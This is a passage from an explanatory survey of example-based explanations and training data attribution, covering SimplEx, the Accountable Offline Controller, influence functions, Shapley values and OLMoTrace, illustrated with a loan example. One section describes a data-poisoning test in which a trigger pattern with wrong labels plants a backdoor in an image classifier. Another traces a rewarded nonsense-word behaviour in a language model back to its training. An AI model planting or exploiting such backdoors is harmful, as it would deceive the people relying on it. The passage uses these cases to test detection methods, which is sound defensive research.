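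The choice of corpus can also reverse the impression an explanation gives. For one British patient whom the network misclassified, the explanation drawn from an American corpus used very similar patients, all correctly classified, which would reassure a doctor. When the corpus was British, the network had misclassified the patient with the largest weight. Both explanations are accurate about the network's coordinates, but only the British one gives a reason to doubt the classification.

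A fixed corpus may still allow more than one valid mixture, as it did for N. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no corpus case is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding to 1. A corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most one more case than the space has coordinates. Their cancer network used 50 coordinates, so the guarantee can cover a corpus of at most 51 patients, and the corpora in their experiments had 100 and 1,000.

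SimplEx also addresses the complaint that a prototype's similarity score doesn't show what the similarity depends on. It starts from an average patient, gradually changes every feature to match a cited patient, and adds up how far each feature's change moves the point towards the new case. Nine of the ten clinicians whom Crabbé and colleagues consulted agreed that it matters which features make two patients alike. Six thought the size of the weights was important, and only four wanted to choose the corpus themselves. They gave opinions on one worked example, in which a patient called Joe was 66% Bill and 34% Max, and made no decisions with it.

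### Choosing an action from mixtures

The Accountable Offline Controller (AOC) of Sun and colleagues uses the same mathematics to make the decision itself. It is meant for treatment and other tasks that involve a sequence of actions, and it learns only from past records. Each stored case consists of what someone observed, what had happened before, what they did, and a number v for how well things went afterwards, which might be the sum of all later rewards, with more distant ones counting less.

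1. It trains a network on all the records to predict v from the observation, the history and the action. The last layer before the output becomes the representation space, in which predicted value is a weighted sum of the coordinates.
2. Faced with a new situation, it draws candidate actions at random, typically 100. Each candidate, combined with the situation and its history, becomes a point in the space.
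3. For each point, it looks for a small set of stored cases that surrounds it. In a space with d coordinates, d + 1 cases are enough, and AOC tries to find the set that encloses the smallest volume.
4. It finds the weights that rebuild the point, notes the residual, and estimates the action's value as w₁·v₁ + … + wₘ·vₘ.
5. It discards the candidates with large residuals and takes the remaining action with the highest estimate.

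In step 3, AOC's rule selects D and E as the people the lender should cite for N, because they form only a line, which has no area, while B, C, D and A, C, D each form a triangle. Sun and colleagues prove that there is only one way to weight such a smallest set. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the program searches only among the 2(d + 1) stored cases nearest to the point. Even then, a decision with 100 candidate actions can take several seconds.

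The loan example mixes raw incomes and missed payments, whereas AOC would mix learned coordinates, in which N might lie between B and C and the weights might be different. The example also differs in that its table records only one action, because all five applicants received loans. AOC could estimate the value of lending to N, but it would have no past refusals from which to compose the value of refusing. The lender has to supply that value, as it does by requiring a chance of repayment above one half.

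Step 5 is also less strict than the paper's formula suggests. The program keeps a fixed share of the candidates, while the formula sets a fixed limit on the residual. At a setting of 0.5, for instance, the program keeps the half with the smallest residuals. Some action therefore always passes, even for a patient who resembles nobody in the records. A hospital that wanted the system to decline such cases would also need an absolute limit. That limit could probably be based on the residual, which rose sharply as a simulated walking robot's performance collapsed when Sun and colleagues disturbed it with random noise.

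### What the error bound leaves out

AOC inherits SimplEx's error bound, but the bound covers less of AOC's calculation. It limits the difference between the network's output for a new point and the mixture of the network's outputs for the stored cases. AOC mixes the recorded values instead, and the two mixtures agree only if the network fits its training data perfectly.

Suppose a lender's network represents applicant N as an exact weighted average of two past applicants, D and E, with weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The network gives D a repayment chance of 0.2 and E one of 0.9, so its output for N is 0.42. Applying the same weights to the recorded outcomes, 0 for D and 1 for E, gives 0.31. The two estimates differ by 0.11 even though the weighted average reproduces N's representation with zero residual.

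The bound also does not indicate whether N would repay. Two patients with the same coordinates can respond differently to the same treatment, possibly because of something nobody recorded. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution when the outcomes of the cited cases vary widely. N's estimate of 0.31 calls for such caution because it comes from one default and one repayment.

### Tests on simulated machines

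The main experiment uses a pendulum that a motor must swing upright and hold there. Sun and colleagues altered this standard task so that in half of the records the motor pushes the opposite way from the command. The controller must infer which kind of pendulum it has from recent movements. This imitates patients who respond in opposite ways to the same drug.

The experiments compared AOC with two nearest-neighbour controllers and three black boxes. One black box imitates the recorded actions, one learns the value of each action directly, and one learns how the pendulum moves and plans ahead. Higher scores are better, and each score is an average over eight runs.

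| Controller | 100,000 steps of data | 300,000 steps | 600,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | −1.39 | −1.25 | −0.60 |
| Several nearest neighbours | −849.45 | −670.51 | −645.72 |
| Single nearest neighbour | −557.07 | −690.49 | −512.71 |
| Imitation network | −422.77 | −225.32 | −126.74 |
| Value-learning network | −4.10 | −11.95 | −15.27 |
| Planning network | −1.50 | −1.34 | −1.41 |

AOC matched the best black box and far outperformed the other controllers that can cite past cases. With the least data, its lead over the planner was much smaller than the variation between its own runs. Sun and colleagues call 100,000 steps a low-data setting. That may be true for robotics, but many hospitals would have fewer records of a rare treatment.

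This result also depends on discarding the candidate actions with the largest residuals. With 300,000 steps of data, AOC scored −2.05 when it kept the 30% of candidates with the smallest residuals and −1.25 when it kept half. It scored −503 when it kept 90% and −853 when it kept all of them, which is worse than either nearest-neighbour controller. The score probably fell because picking the highest of 100 estimates favours those that are too high, and the estimates are least reliable far from the data.

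The number of stored cases that AOC searches for each mixture matters as much. AOC scored −670.51 when it could choose only from the single nearest case, −510.39 with the ten nearest, and −1.25 with 20. With 100, the score fell slightly to −2.06. (The score for one case and its spread are identical to those for several nearest neighbours in the main comparison, so the two results may come from the same runs.) Too few candidates cannot surround the new point, and Sun and colleagues recommend using roughly as many candidates as there are coordinates. A hospital that wanted shorter explanations therefore could not just cut the candidates to two or three.

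These settings do not carry over between tasks. In a maze with two gates, keeping half of the actions scored −3.10, close to the worst result, while keeping only a tenth scored 6.97. Somebody has to tune the filter for each use, and they could not do that by trial and error with real patients.

AOC also did well at landing a simulated spacecraft. With a million steps of data, it scored about 254, level with the value-learning network. It failed on a two-legged walking robot, scoring −90, because the robot has four motors to control at once and random sampling seldom finds a good combination of actions for them. When the imitation network proposed the candidate actions and AOC chose among them, the score rose to 277, compared with 209 for the imitation network alone. In this version, the candidates come from a black box, so the cited cases can explain only the choice among them.

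In another maze, the cited cases changed during the task. Sun and colleagues recorded 250 trips by each of four expert controllers, none of which travelled the whole way from AOC's start to its goal. AOC reached the goal by following one expert to a gate in the middle and another from there, and the cases behind each step came from the expert it was following.

They then changed how often one expert's trips appeared in the data. With three copies of each trip, AOC went through that expert's gate on 69 of 100 attempts. With only a quarter of the trips, it did so on 17. It reached the goal on more than 90 attempts in both cases. They present this as a way to adapt AOC to a user's wishes, but it also means that a habit can influence decisions just because it appears more often in the data, even though copying a trip adds no evidence that its route is better.

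### Oxygen on a hospital ward

The only test on real patients uses a variant called the Accountable Behavior Clone (ABC), because the ward's records contain no rewards. ABC trains its network to predict the clinicians' actions and applies the mixture weights to those actions instead of to outcomes. If oxygen therapy is coded as 1 and no oxygen therapy as 0, the result is the weighted share of the cited patients who received oxygen.

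The data cover more than 6,000 patients with conditions such as pneumonia and sepsis. Each patient's record contains 8 fixed facts and 35 measurements that change over time, including blood pressure and laboratory results. Sun and colleagues trained on ten parts of the data and tested on one. Over ten runs, ABC's decisions matched the clinicians' about as often as an ordinary neural network's did, and more often than those of nearest neighbours.

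Agreement with the clinicians doesn't show that the patients did well. The test also leaves the main version of AOC untested on patients, because ABC doesn't estimate the value of an action or search for a better action.

ABC's citations may be most useful when they conflict. For a patient near the boundary between the two treatments, all the nearest neighbours may have received oxygen, which makes the decision look easy. ABC needs cases on every side of the patient, so it may have to cite some who received oxygen and some who did not. Sun and colleagues suggest that doctors should look more closely at such patients. This is reasonable, but they support it only with plots of individual patients and don't count how often mixed citations accompanied a wrong answer.

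### How far the trace reaches

Sun and colleagues describe all of AOC's decisions as transparent and traceable. This is true of step 4, where AOC computes the value of an action from a few named cases, and anyone with the cases' coordinates and recorded values can check the sum. The link to past cases is a computation link, and it involves far fewer examples than the hundreds in a random forest.

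But the network that set the coordinates was trained on every record, so a past case can affect the decision without being cited, as it can in a forest.

The cited cases also don't fully explain the choice. AOC picks an action because its estimate is higher than those of the alternatives, and each alternative has its own supporting cases. With 100 candidates and half of them filtered out, a full trace would cover 50 mixtures. Sun and colleagues give the example of allocating a ventilator, where the decision should be based on comparing the likely results of using it with those of not using it. A patient's family would therefore need to see at least two sets of past patients, one for each option.

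*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, also from 2023, ties learned behaviour to past cases too, although Sun and colleagues call AOC the first example-based explanation for policy learning. The paper's method attributes the decisions of an already trained system to sequences in its training data. It estimates how sensitive a decision is to a set of sequences, but does not build the decision out of them.

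*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later used mixtures to investigate bad answers from language models trained on human preferences. Each training example is a comparison that records which of two answers a person preferred. For a bad answer, the method searches for nearby comparisons whose mixture matches the answer's coordinates, then trains the model to unlearn those comparisons.

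Several mixtures may match the same answer, so Liu and colleagues look for the one made of the closest comparisons. If no mixture matches, they first move the answer to the nearest point that a mixture can reach. The comparisons then explain the moved point, and how well they explain the original answer depends on the distance between the two.

Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the cases in a mixture made a difference to the model. Crabbé and colleagues found that scores for how much each case had helped the network's prediction made poor mixture weights, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Checking whether cases made a difference requires retraining the model without them, or doing something equivalent. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a simulated car by replaying its training log with chosen experiences left out. Sun and colleagues did not make this check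 on the cases AOC cites.

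## Measuring which training examples changed a decision

Retraining the model without one past applicant puts a number on that applicant's influence:

influence of applicant k = output after training without k − output after training on everyone

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. The output can be any number the trained model produces, such as N's estimated chance of repaying.

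### Deleting the five applicants in turn

Under the three-neighbour rule, with income divided by ten, the lender bases its refusal of N on D, E and C. If any one of these is deleted, B, the next nearest, replaces it.

| Deleted | Three nearest | Estimated chance that N repays | Decision | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | D, E, C | 0.33 | refuse | |
| A | D, E, C | 0.33 | refuse | 0 |
| B | D, E, C | 0.33 | refuse | 0 |
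| C | D, E, B | 0.67 | approve | +0.33 |
| D | E, C, B | 0.67 | approve | +0.33 |
| E | D, C, B | 0.33 | refuse | 0 |

If either C or D had been missing from the data, the lender would have approved N. Deleting E would have made no difference, because B would have taken E's place and B repaid too. The refusal therefore has a computation link to E, because E's outcome goes into the average, but no influence link to E.

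This table takes little computation to produce for a neighbour rule, which has nothing to retrain. A lender with a neural network and 100,000 past borrowers would have to train the network another 100,000 times for the same table. Most research on training data attribution is about predicting the results of those runs without doing them.

### The influence-function approximation

The best-known prediction method comes from 1970s statistics. Koh and Liang revived it for machine learning in 2017, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) recount in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. The method calculates what would happen if an example counted slightly less, then extrapolates to predict the effect of deleting it.

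1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. At the best setting, the average loss has a slope of zero, because the examples pull the parameters in different directions and the pulls cancel out.
2. Subtract ε times example k's loss from the average. With n examples, ε = 1/n removes example k completely.
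3. The pulls no longer cancel. The slope is now −ε·gₖ, where gₖ is the gradient of example k's loss, meaning how steeply that loss changes with each parameter.
4. The parameters move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature H, which is how quickly the slope changes along the way. Where the curvature is high, a short move is enough. The move is approximately ε·H⁻¹·gₖ.
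5. Multiplying the move by the gradient of the output, which describes how the output responds to each parameter, gives the predicted change.

For full removal, this becomes

change in output ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of output) × H⁻¹ × gₖ

A simple model lets us compare the approximation with the exact result. Suppose the lender ignores income and missed payments and gives everyone the same estimate θ, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² for each past applicant. The best θ is the average outcome, 3/5 = 0.60. D defaulted, so the gradient of D's loss is 0.60 − 0 = 0.60. The curvature is 1, and the output is θ itself, so the output's gradient is also 1. The predicted effect of removing D is 1/5 × 0.60 = 0.12. The actual average of the other four outcomes is 0.75, a change of 0.15.

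The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature for all five applicants, but removing D removes a fifth of it. Dividing 0.12 by the remaining 0.8 gives exactly 0.15. With 5,000 borrowers, the error would be only 0.02% of the change.

Larger models cause more serious problems. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training reaches it, and that the output changes smoothly as an example loses weight. Neural networks generally fail the first two conditions, and the three-neighbour rule fails the third because its estimate jumps from 1/3 to 2/3. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it perhaps surprising that influence functions work for neural networks. Their explanation is that, after long enough training, the formula approximates following an example's effect through the training steps, even if the loss has many low points.

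The curvature matrix H is also too large to compute directly. For a network with a million parameters, H has a million rows and a million columns. Practical methods therefore compress the gradients and approximate H from them, which adds further error.

### Shapley values

Deleting one example at a time can miss the influence of examples that duplicate each other. Under the original nearest-case rule, which chose C, deleting C doesn't change the refusal because D becomes the nearest case, and deleting D doesn't change it because C is still nearer. Both therefore have zero influence by this measure, but deleting both makes B the nearest case and gets N the loan.

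The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging the difference an example makes when it is added to the data, over every order in which the examples could be added one by one. Suppose the lender approves everyone when it has no files. Whichever of C and D is added first then changes N's approval to a refusal. Each comes first in half the orders, so C and D each get half the responsibility for the refusal, and A, B and E get none.

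*Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, points out that an exact calculation requires 2ⁿ training runs, one for each possible subset of n examples. Five applicants have 32 subsets, and fifty have more than a million billion, so methods such as Data Shapley (2019) have to estimate the values.

### Following the training steps

A neural network learns through a long series of small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples. Another family of methods tracks an example's effect from the step where the network used it to the end of training.

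Suppose the lender learns its single estimate by starting at 0.5 and moving halfway towards the outcome of A, then B, C, D and E. The estimate goes to 0.75, 0.88, 0.44, 0.22 and finally 0.61. Skipping E's step would leave it at 0.22, a change of −0.39. Skipping A's step would give 0.59, a change of only −0.02. A and E both repaid, but later steps have almost erased A's effect. In this run, influence depends on the order of the files as well as what is in them.

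For a real network, the calculation multiplies the example's gradient by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and then adjusts the result for the curvature at every later step. This requires a log of the batches and saved copies of the model, so a lender that kept only the finished model could not do it. TracIn, a 2020 method that needs less computation, multiplies the training example's gradient by the new case's gradient at several saved copies of the model and adds up the results.

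Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, proposed a simpler log that records how much each weight changed whenever an example was in the batch. For a given decision, the method finds the most active weight and cites the example that changed it most. The cited example differs between runs, which Khadivpour and colleagues consider a strength because it reflects the history of the actual model. But the method doesn't estimate what would have happened without the example, and it gives every example in a batch equal responsibility for the change.

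One experiment tested whether the cited training examples helped a second network judge if an image classifier had made a mistake. The second network was right 64% of the time with examples from Responsibility, 61% with examples from influence functions and 59% with no examples.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the real one. One kind, the datamodel, is a weighted sum that predicts the real model's output from which examples were in the training data. It is fitted to the outputs of many copies of the real model, each trained on a random subset of the data, and the weight on example C is C's score. *TRAK* (2023) combines this idea with gradients. It calculates scores from compressed gradients in several models, each trained on a different random subset, and averages the scores.

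| Family | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | the data and the whole training procedure | at least one run per example, or 2ⁿ for exact Shapley values |
| Influence functions | the finished model and a gradient for every example | storing the gradients and approximating the curvature |
| Following training steps | a training log and saved copies of the model | calculations across the whole training run |
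| Surrogate models | models trained on subsets, or compressed gradients | many training runs, or a large store of gradients |

An applicant such as N can use none of these methods without the lender's cooperation, because they all require the training data.

### Agreement with actual retraining

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compared the predicted influence of training passages with the effect of actually removing them, using GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained the model on 1,024 passages, then trained it again 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. Because chance affects every run, they repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, making 2,550 runs in all.

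For each of 487 test passages, the study ranked the 50 deletions by their actual and predicted effects on the model's loss. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two influence-function methods had average correlations of 0.36 and 0.40. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means a little over a third of all pairs of deletions are in the wrong order. The scores are also averages over 50 trained copies of the model, whereas most lenders would have one.

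Methods that follow the training steps vary much more. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found rank correlations from about 0.02 to 0.84 in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They tested a narrower kind of removal, leaving an example out of a single step and keeping everything else about the run the same.

Much of the error arose because the usual formula assumes plain gradient descent, while most modern models train with AdamW, which gives each parameter its own step size and carries momentum over from earlier steps. Adapting the formula to AdamW raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 in the best case, for GPT-2. For a model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

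Even with the right formula, errors grow with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the example. Scores for examples the model saw early are therefore the least reliable. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error. A lender could use these estimates to decide which scores to ignore.

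Checking the scores with the standard tests usually takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), so the tests are impractical for choosing a method's settings in ordinary use. The published figures tend to come from models small enough to retrain many times, and they may not apply to a much larger model.

### This model or an average one

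Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence scores also change between runs, and so does the set of examples identified as influential. Someone who deletes data because it scored low in one run may find that it matters in the next.

One response, used in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), is to treat the true influence of an example as its average effect over many random training runs. But this average can hide a change in how much the runs differ from one another. In an artificial example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, deleting one data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different runs much more scattered. If deleting a past borrower had that effect on N's estimate,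 N's result would depend more on the randomness of training.

Averaging also changes what is measured. Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, as *MAGIC* (2025) points out, not how one particular model would have behaved with different data. But one particular model refused N. To find out whether that model would have approved N without C, the lender has to repeat the original training run without C, using the same starting values and batch order, which it can do only if it recorded them at the time. The average is more useful to a lender that wants to know whether its data will keep producing bad decisions.

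### Groups of examples

Most methods score a group by adding up the scores of its members, but the sum can be wrong even for a simple average. Removing both C and D from the five outcomes raises the average from 0.60 to 1.00, a change of 0.40. Removing either one alone raises it by 0.15, so the two separate changes add up to 0.30, and the influence-function predictions add up to only 0.24.

To test the predictions for groups of examples, researchers delete random subsets of the training data, retrain the model, and compare the actual changes with the summed scores. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) recommends training several times on each subset to average out chance differences between runs. In such a test on GPT2-small, the method of Li and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.14 when it stored 4.1 gibibytes of gradients and 0.21 when it stored 16.6 gibibytes.

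The scores are better at separating the most helpful examples from the most harmful ones. Li and colleagues took 232,585 training passages and deleted the 10% with the highest scores for a given test passage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 7.9. When they deleted the lowest-scoring 10% instead, perplexity fell by 2.7. Both models trained on the same amount of data, so the difference comes from which passages were deleted. The experiment covered only ten test passages.

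The most relevant test for a decision about a person may be brittleness, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes as the number of top-scoring examples one must remove to reverse a prediction. Reversing N's refusal takes one deletion under the three-neighbour rule and two under the nearest-case rule.

### Scoring a set by the information it provides

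Tailor and colleagues avoid adding up individual scores. They score a whole set of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it:

information loss = ½ × ln(variance without the set ÷ variance with the set)

Suppose two past applicants are identical to N. In a simple model, the variance of the prediction for N might be 1 with neither, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with both. Removing one loses ½ × ln(1.5) = 0.20 units of information, because the other still provides most of what the two provided together. Removing both loses ½ × ln(3) = 0.55 units, more than twice as much.

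To measure uncertainty in a trained network, Tailor and colleagues replace it with a statistical surrogate that treats two cases as similar if their outputs depend on the network's parameters in similar ways. Given these similarities, the score does not depend on whether the past applicants repaid, so it can identify which of them made the lender more certain about N, but not whether they counted for or against the loan.

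In one test, researchers put a small pattern in the corner of 1% of a set of training images and gave those images the wrong label, so the network learned to misread any image with the pattern. They then used each method to look for the 50 altered images behind such a mistake. Information loss found all of them, a standard influence-function method found 6% and TRAK found 1%. However, looking for similar images in the network's representation space found 98.5%, so the test doesn't show that information loss is much better than a similarity search.

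Similarity did so well because the images that caused the mistake all contained the same pattern, but it often fails in other cases. Li and colleagues retrieved training examples for each query to OLMo-3-7B, a language model, and trained the model on them for one more step. An AI judge rated examples from a similarity search as more relevant than those from an older influence method, but training on the similarity examples raised the probability of the target answer only about a quarter as much.

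Tailor and colleagues also deleted the top-scoring examples and retrained to see how many correct predictions became wrong. Their methods did best on clothing images and about as well as TRAK on photographs of objects and animals. On a language task, a standard influence-function method did better when they deleted only a few examples.

### When a model creates its own training data

The Accountable Offline Controller learned from a fixed set of records. In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system acts, receives a reward, updates itself and then acts again. Each update affects the data it learns from next, so deleting one early record could change every update and record after it.

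In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After a short warm-up on examples, the model received a bonus during early training whenever certain replies contained a nonsense word. It learned to produce that word in response to another word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded replies reduced this behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random replies had no effect, so the rewarded replies were a cause.

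About 40% of the replies the attribution methods selected were correct, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the nonsense word, did as well or better in two of the three runs. The bonus had made the rewards more varied, which led to larger updates, so the methods were mostly detecting when the model had learned something. Among steps from the period when the bonus applied, no method did much better than chance, partly because each step had only one gradient for all its replies.

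Scoring each reply separately gave unstable results. After Nautiyal adjusted for how fluent the replies were, the three runs scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The second model's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when it generated new replies, and was no longer clearly above chance. The gradient of the nonsense word itself gave a consistent signal in all three runs, so scoring parts of a reply may work better. These results come from one small model and one artificial behaviour.

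*RL-IF* (2026) reports more success with simulated robots. On two tasks, its method, which accounts for a record's long-term effects, predicted the results of deleting groups of 4,096 records much better than TracIn did. The tests used groups because the effect of a single record is extremely hard to separate from noise, which is a serious limit for someone asking about one past case.

### Inflating a score

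Attribution scores can also determine who gets paid. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data, and a central server combines their model updates. A group of hospitals might use the scores to divide the proceeds according to how much each one's data improved the model.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that one participant can inflate its share of the credit. They simulated ten participants and let the one with the lowest Shapley-based score manipulate its updates. In one setting, its share rose from 5% to 17% and its rank from tenth to second, while the model's accuracy went from 76.8% to 77.6%. Across nine combinations of data and network, it finished between second and seventh. Scores based on leaving out one participant at a time were also vulnerable.

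The model's performance was only roughly preserved, although Gao and colleagues describe it as preserved. Accuracy fell by more than four percentage points in one combination and rose by seven in another, so part of the extra credit may have been deserved. Still, a server that checks only for a drop in accuracy would often miss the manipulation. A common defence, which discards unusual updates, did worse than picking a suspect at random.

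The experiment concerned whole organisations rather than single records. But people have a reason to manipulate a score that determines payment or blame, and in a joint system some of those people also supply the data.

### What a high score proves

A reliable score shows that the output depends on an example. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from finding sources that support the output. C's default can influence the lender's model to refuse N even if it is poor evidence that N will default.

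Matlin and colleagues also point out that a high score doesn't identify which property of the example mattered, and that a plausible explanation may be wrong. A high score also doesn't show that changing the data will help. They cite an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores for toxicity reduced the model's toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common words and odd fragments in harmless text.

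High scores often belong to unusual or incorrect records. In the simple average, each applicant's gradient is the gap between the estimate and the recorded outcome. The size of this gap is 0.6 for the two defaulters and 0.4 for the three who repaid, so the rarer outcome has more influence per person. A wrong label has the same effect, because it makes a record's outcome differ from those of similar records. Researchers therefore use influence scores to search for labelling errors.

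Suppose a clerk recorded C's loan as a default when C had repaid it. Deleting C would still turn N's refusal into an approval, as in the table. Correcting the record would do the same, since two of the three nearest applicants would then be recorded as having repaid. C's high score is a good reason to check the file, but it can't justify the refusal.

Even an accurate record with high influence may not justify the refusal. C had missed more payments than N, so the lender may have no good reason to treat them alike. Whether C's case should bind the lender is a question of precedent. Showing C's file to N could also breach C's privacy. E had missed as many payments as N and repaid. Under the three-neighbour rule, E has no influence on the refusal, but N would have good reason to mention E in an appeal.

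## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

Suppose the lender gives N's application to a large language model, which generates the answer that two missed payments on an income of 26 make N a poor risk. The model was probably not trained on the files of A to E. Its training examples are web pages, code and other documents, and very few of them record a loan or how it ended. N can still ask where the answer came from, but there are far more examples to search.

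*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives the amount of text used in each stage of training OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public. Pre-training, the first stage, used 3.1 billion documents with about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Mid-training added 34 billion tokens, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, added another 1.6 billion. A search of only the pre-training data would cover 99% of the text but miss the post-training examples that taught the model how to answer a question.

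Each training example also contributes less as the training set grows, and removing a few barely changes the model, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out. Many pre-training documents occur more than ten times, so deleting one copy leaves the others in place. Similarly, under the nearest-case rule, deleting either C or D left the other to produce the same decision.

### Passages with the same words

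OLMoTrace looks for training passages that share exact wording with an answer. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence or line, and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies together how common each token is, so long stretches with rare words come first.
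3. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten training passages, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, against the user's question and the whole answer.

Reading trillions of tokens each time would be too slow, so the first step uses an index. The index lists every position in the training text, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a stretch of the answer, the program looks up where that stretch would fall in the list. The longest match is always at one of the two neighbouring entries, and finding the place takes about 40 steps. On 98 real conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.5 seconds on average.

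Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, another language model, rate how relevant the results were. The first document was on the right topic in 63% of conversations, and 55% of the top five documents were on the right topic. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with a human expert's (a correlation of 0.73). But the developers also used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the system, so the figures may be slightly too high.

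Exact matching fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens but did much worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

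The matches may also fall mostly outside the decision itself. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are usually short, which probably accounts for much of the difference, but N's refusal would be short too. The word "refuse" must occur in millions of documents, so finding it in them would not show why the model used it here.

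Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. They chose word overlap because they assumed that overlapping documents are likely to be influential, but their tests measure relevance rather than influence. A match does prove that the passage was in the training data, so it is a record link.

### Passages with a similar meaning

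A page about late payers could have shaped the answer to N without sharing a phrase with it. Similarity retrieval can find such pages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs designed to be interpretable.

1. Before anyone uses the model, a separate, smaller model reads the training text in about 11 billion chunks. It turns each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
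2. A compression step shrinks each list from 4,096 bytes to 64. The index then takes up 808 gigabytes, where the full lists would need about 45 terabytes.
3. When Steerling has written an answer, the program splits it into chunks, runs each one back through Steerling and averages the internal coordinates over the chunk's tokens.
4. Those coordinates belong to Steerling's representation space, and the index belongs to the smaller model's. A small network, trained for this purpose, translates from one to the other.
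5. The program returns the training chunks whose lists are most similar to the translated one, along with their sources.

To test the index, Madsen and colleagues searched it for 1,000 chunks it already contained. The right chunk was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time, so the compression loses little. The test didn't cover the translation in step 4, because the queries were already in the index's space. It also doesn't show whether Steerling learned anything from the chunks retrieved for a new answer.

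Madsen and colleagues do not estimate the effect of removing a training example, because the calculation is intractable at their scale. They call their method a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". Their summary is less careful and lists training data among the things to which Steerling "attributes" its output.

Steerling has a computation link to its concepts, more than 33,000 of which have names, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, from unnamed ones, and from a remainder, so a user can see how much a named concept contributed to a word's score. A separate search finds the training passages after the answer is complete, and passages close in meaning to the answer may disagree with it. For example, a page arguing that missed payments are a poor guide to default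 could rank highly for N because it is about the same subject.

### Influence estimates at scale

Influence methods try to measure the effect of removing a passage from the training data, which the other two methods do not measure. At this scale, even storing the gradients is a problem, because an uncompressed gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 64 gigabytes per document, and the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents.

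One option is to use much less text. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* tested its method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters by deleting texts and retraining, but used only 2,000 training texts.

*Under the Influence* (2026) examined influence functions on pre-training data. The passages they ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always have the property in question. How many did, and the way they were relevant, varied with model size, the method and what the researchers were trying to explain. When a user asks why a model dates the Space Needle to 1962, a method like this might return a passage about Seattle that never mentions the date.

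It is unclear whether gradient-based methods work better than a word search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a word-search method, does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. The benchmarks may measure different things. *TRAK* describes fact tracing as finding the examples that cause a model to state a fact, but a passage can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from. The benchmark used in *TRAK* partly avoids this problem. An existing model is trained further on a set of abstracts, then tested only on facts that it got wrong before the extra training and right afterward.

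The tail-patch test takes less compute than retraining. Like the test Li and colleagues ran on OLMo-3-7B, it trains the finished model on the top passages for one more step. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses it as a substitute for retraining, but also retrains a model from scratch without the top passages to validate the test. That validation matters because showing a passage to a finished model again is different from never having shown it.

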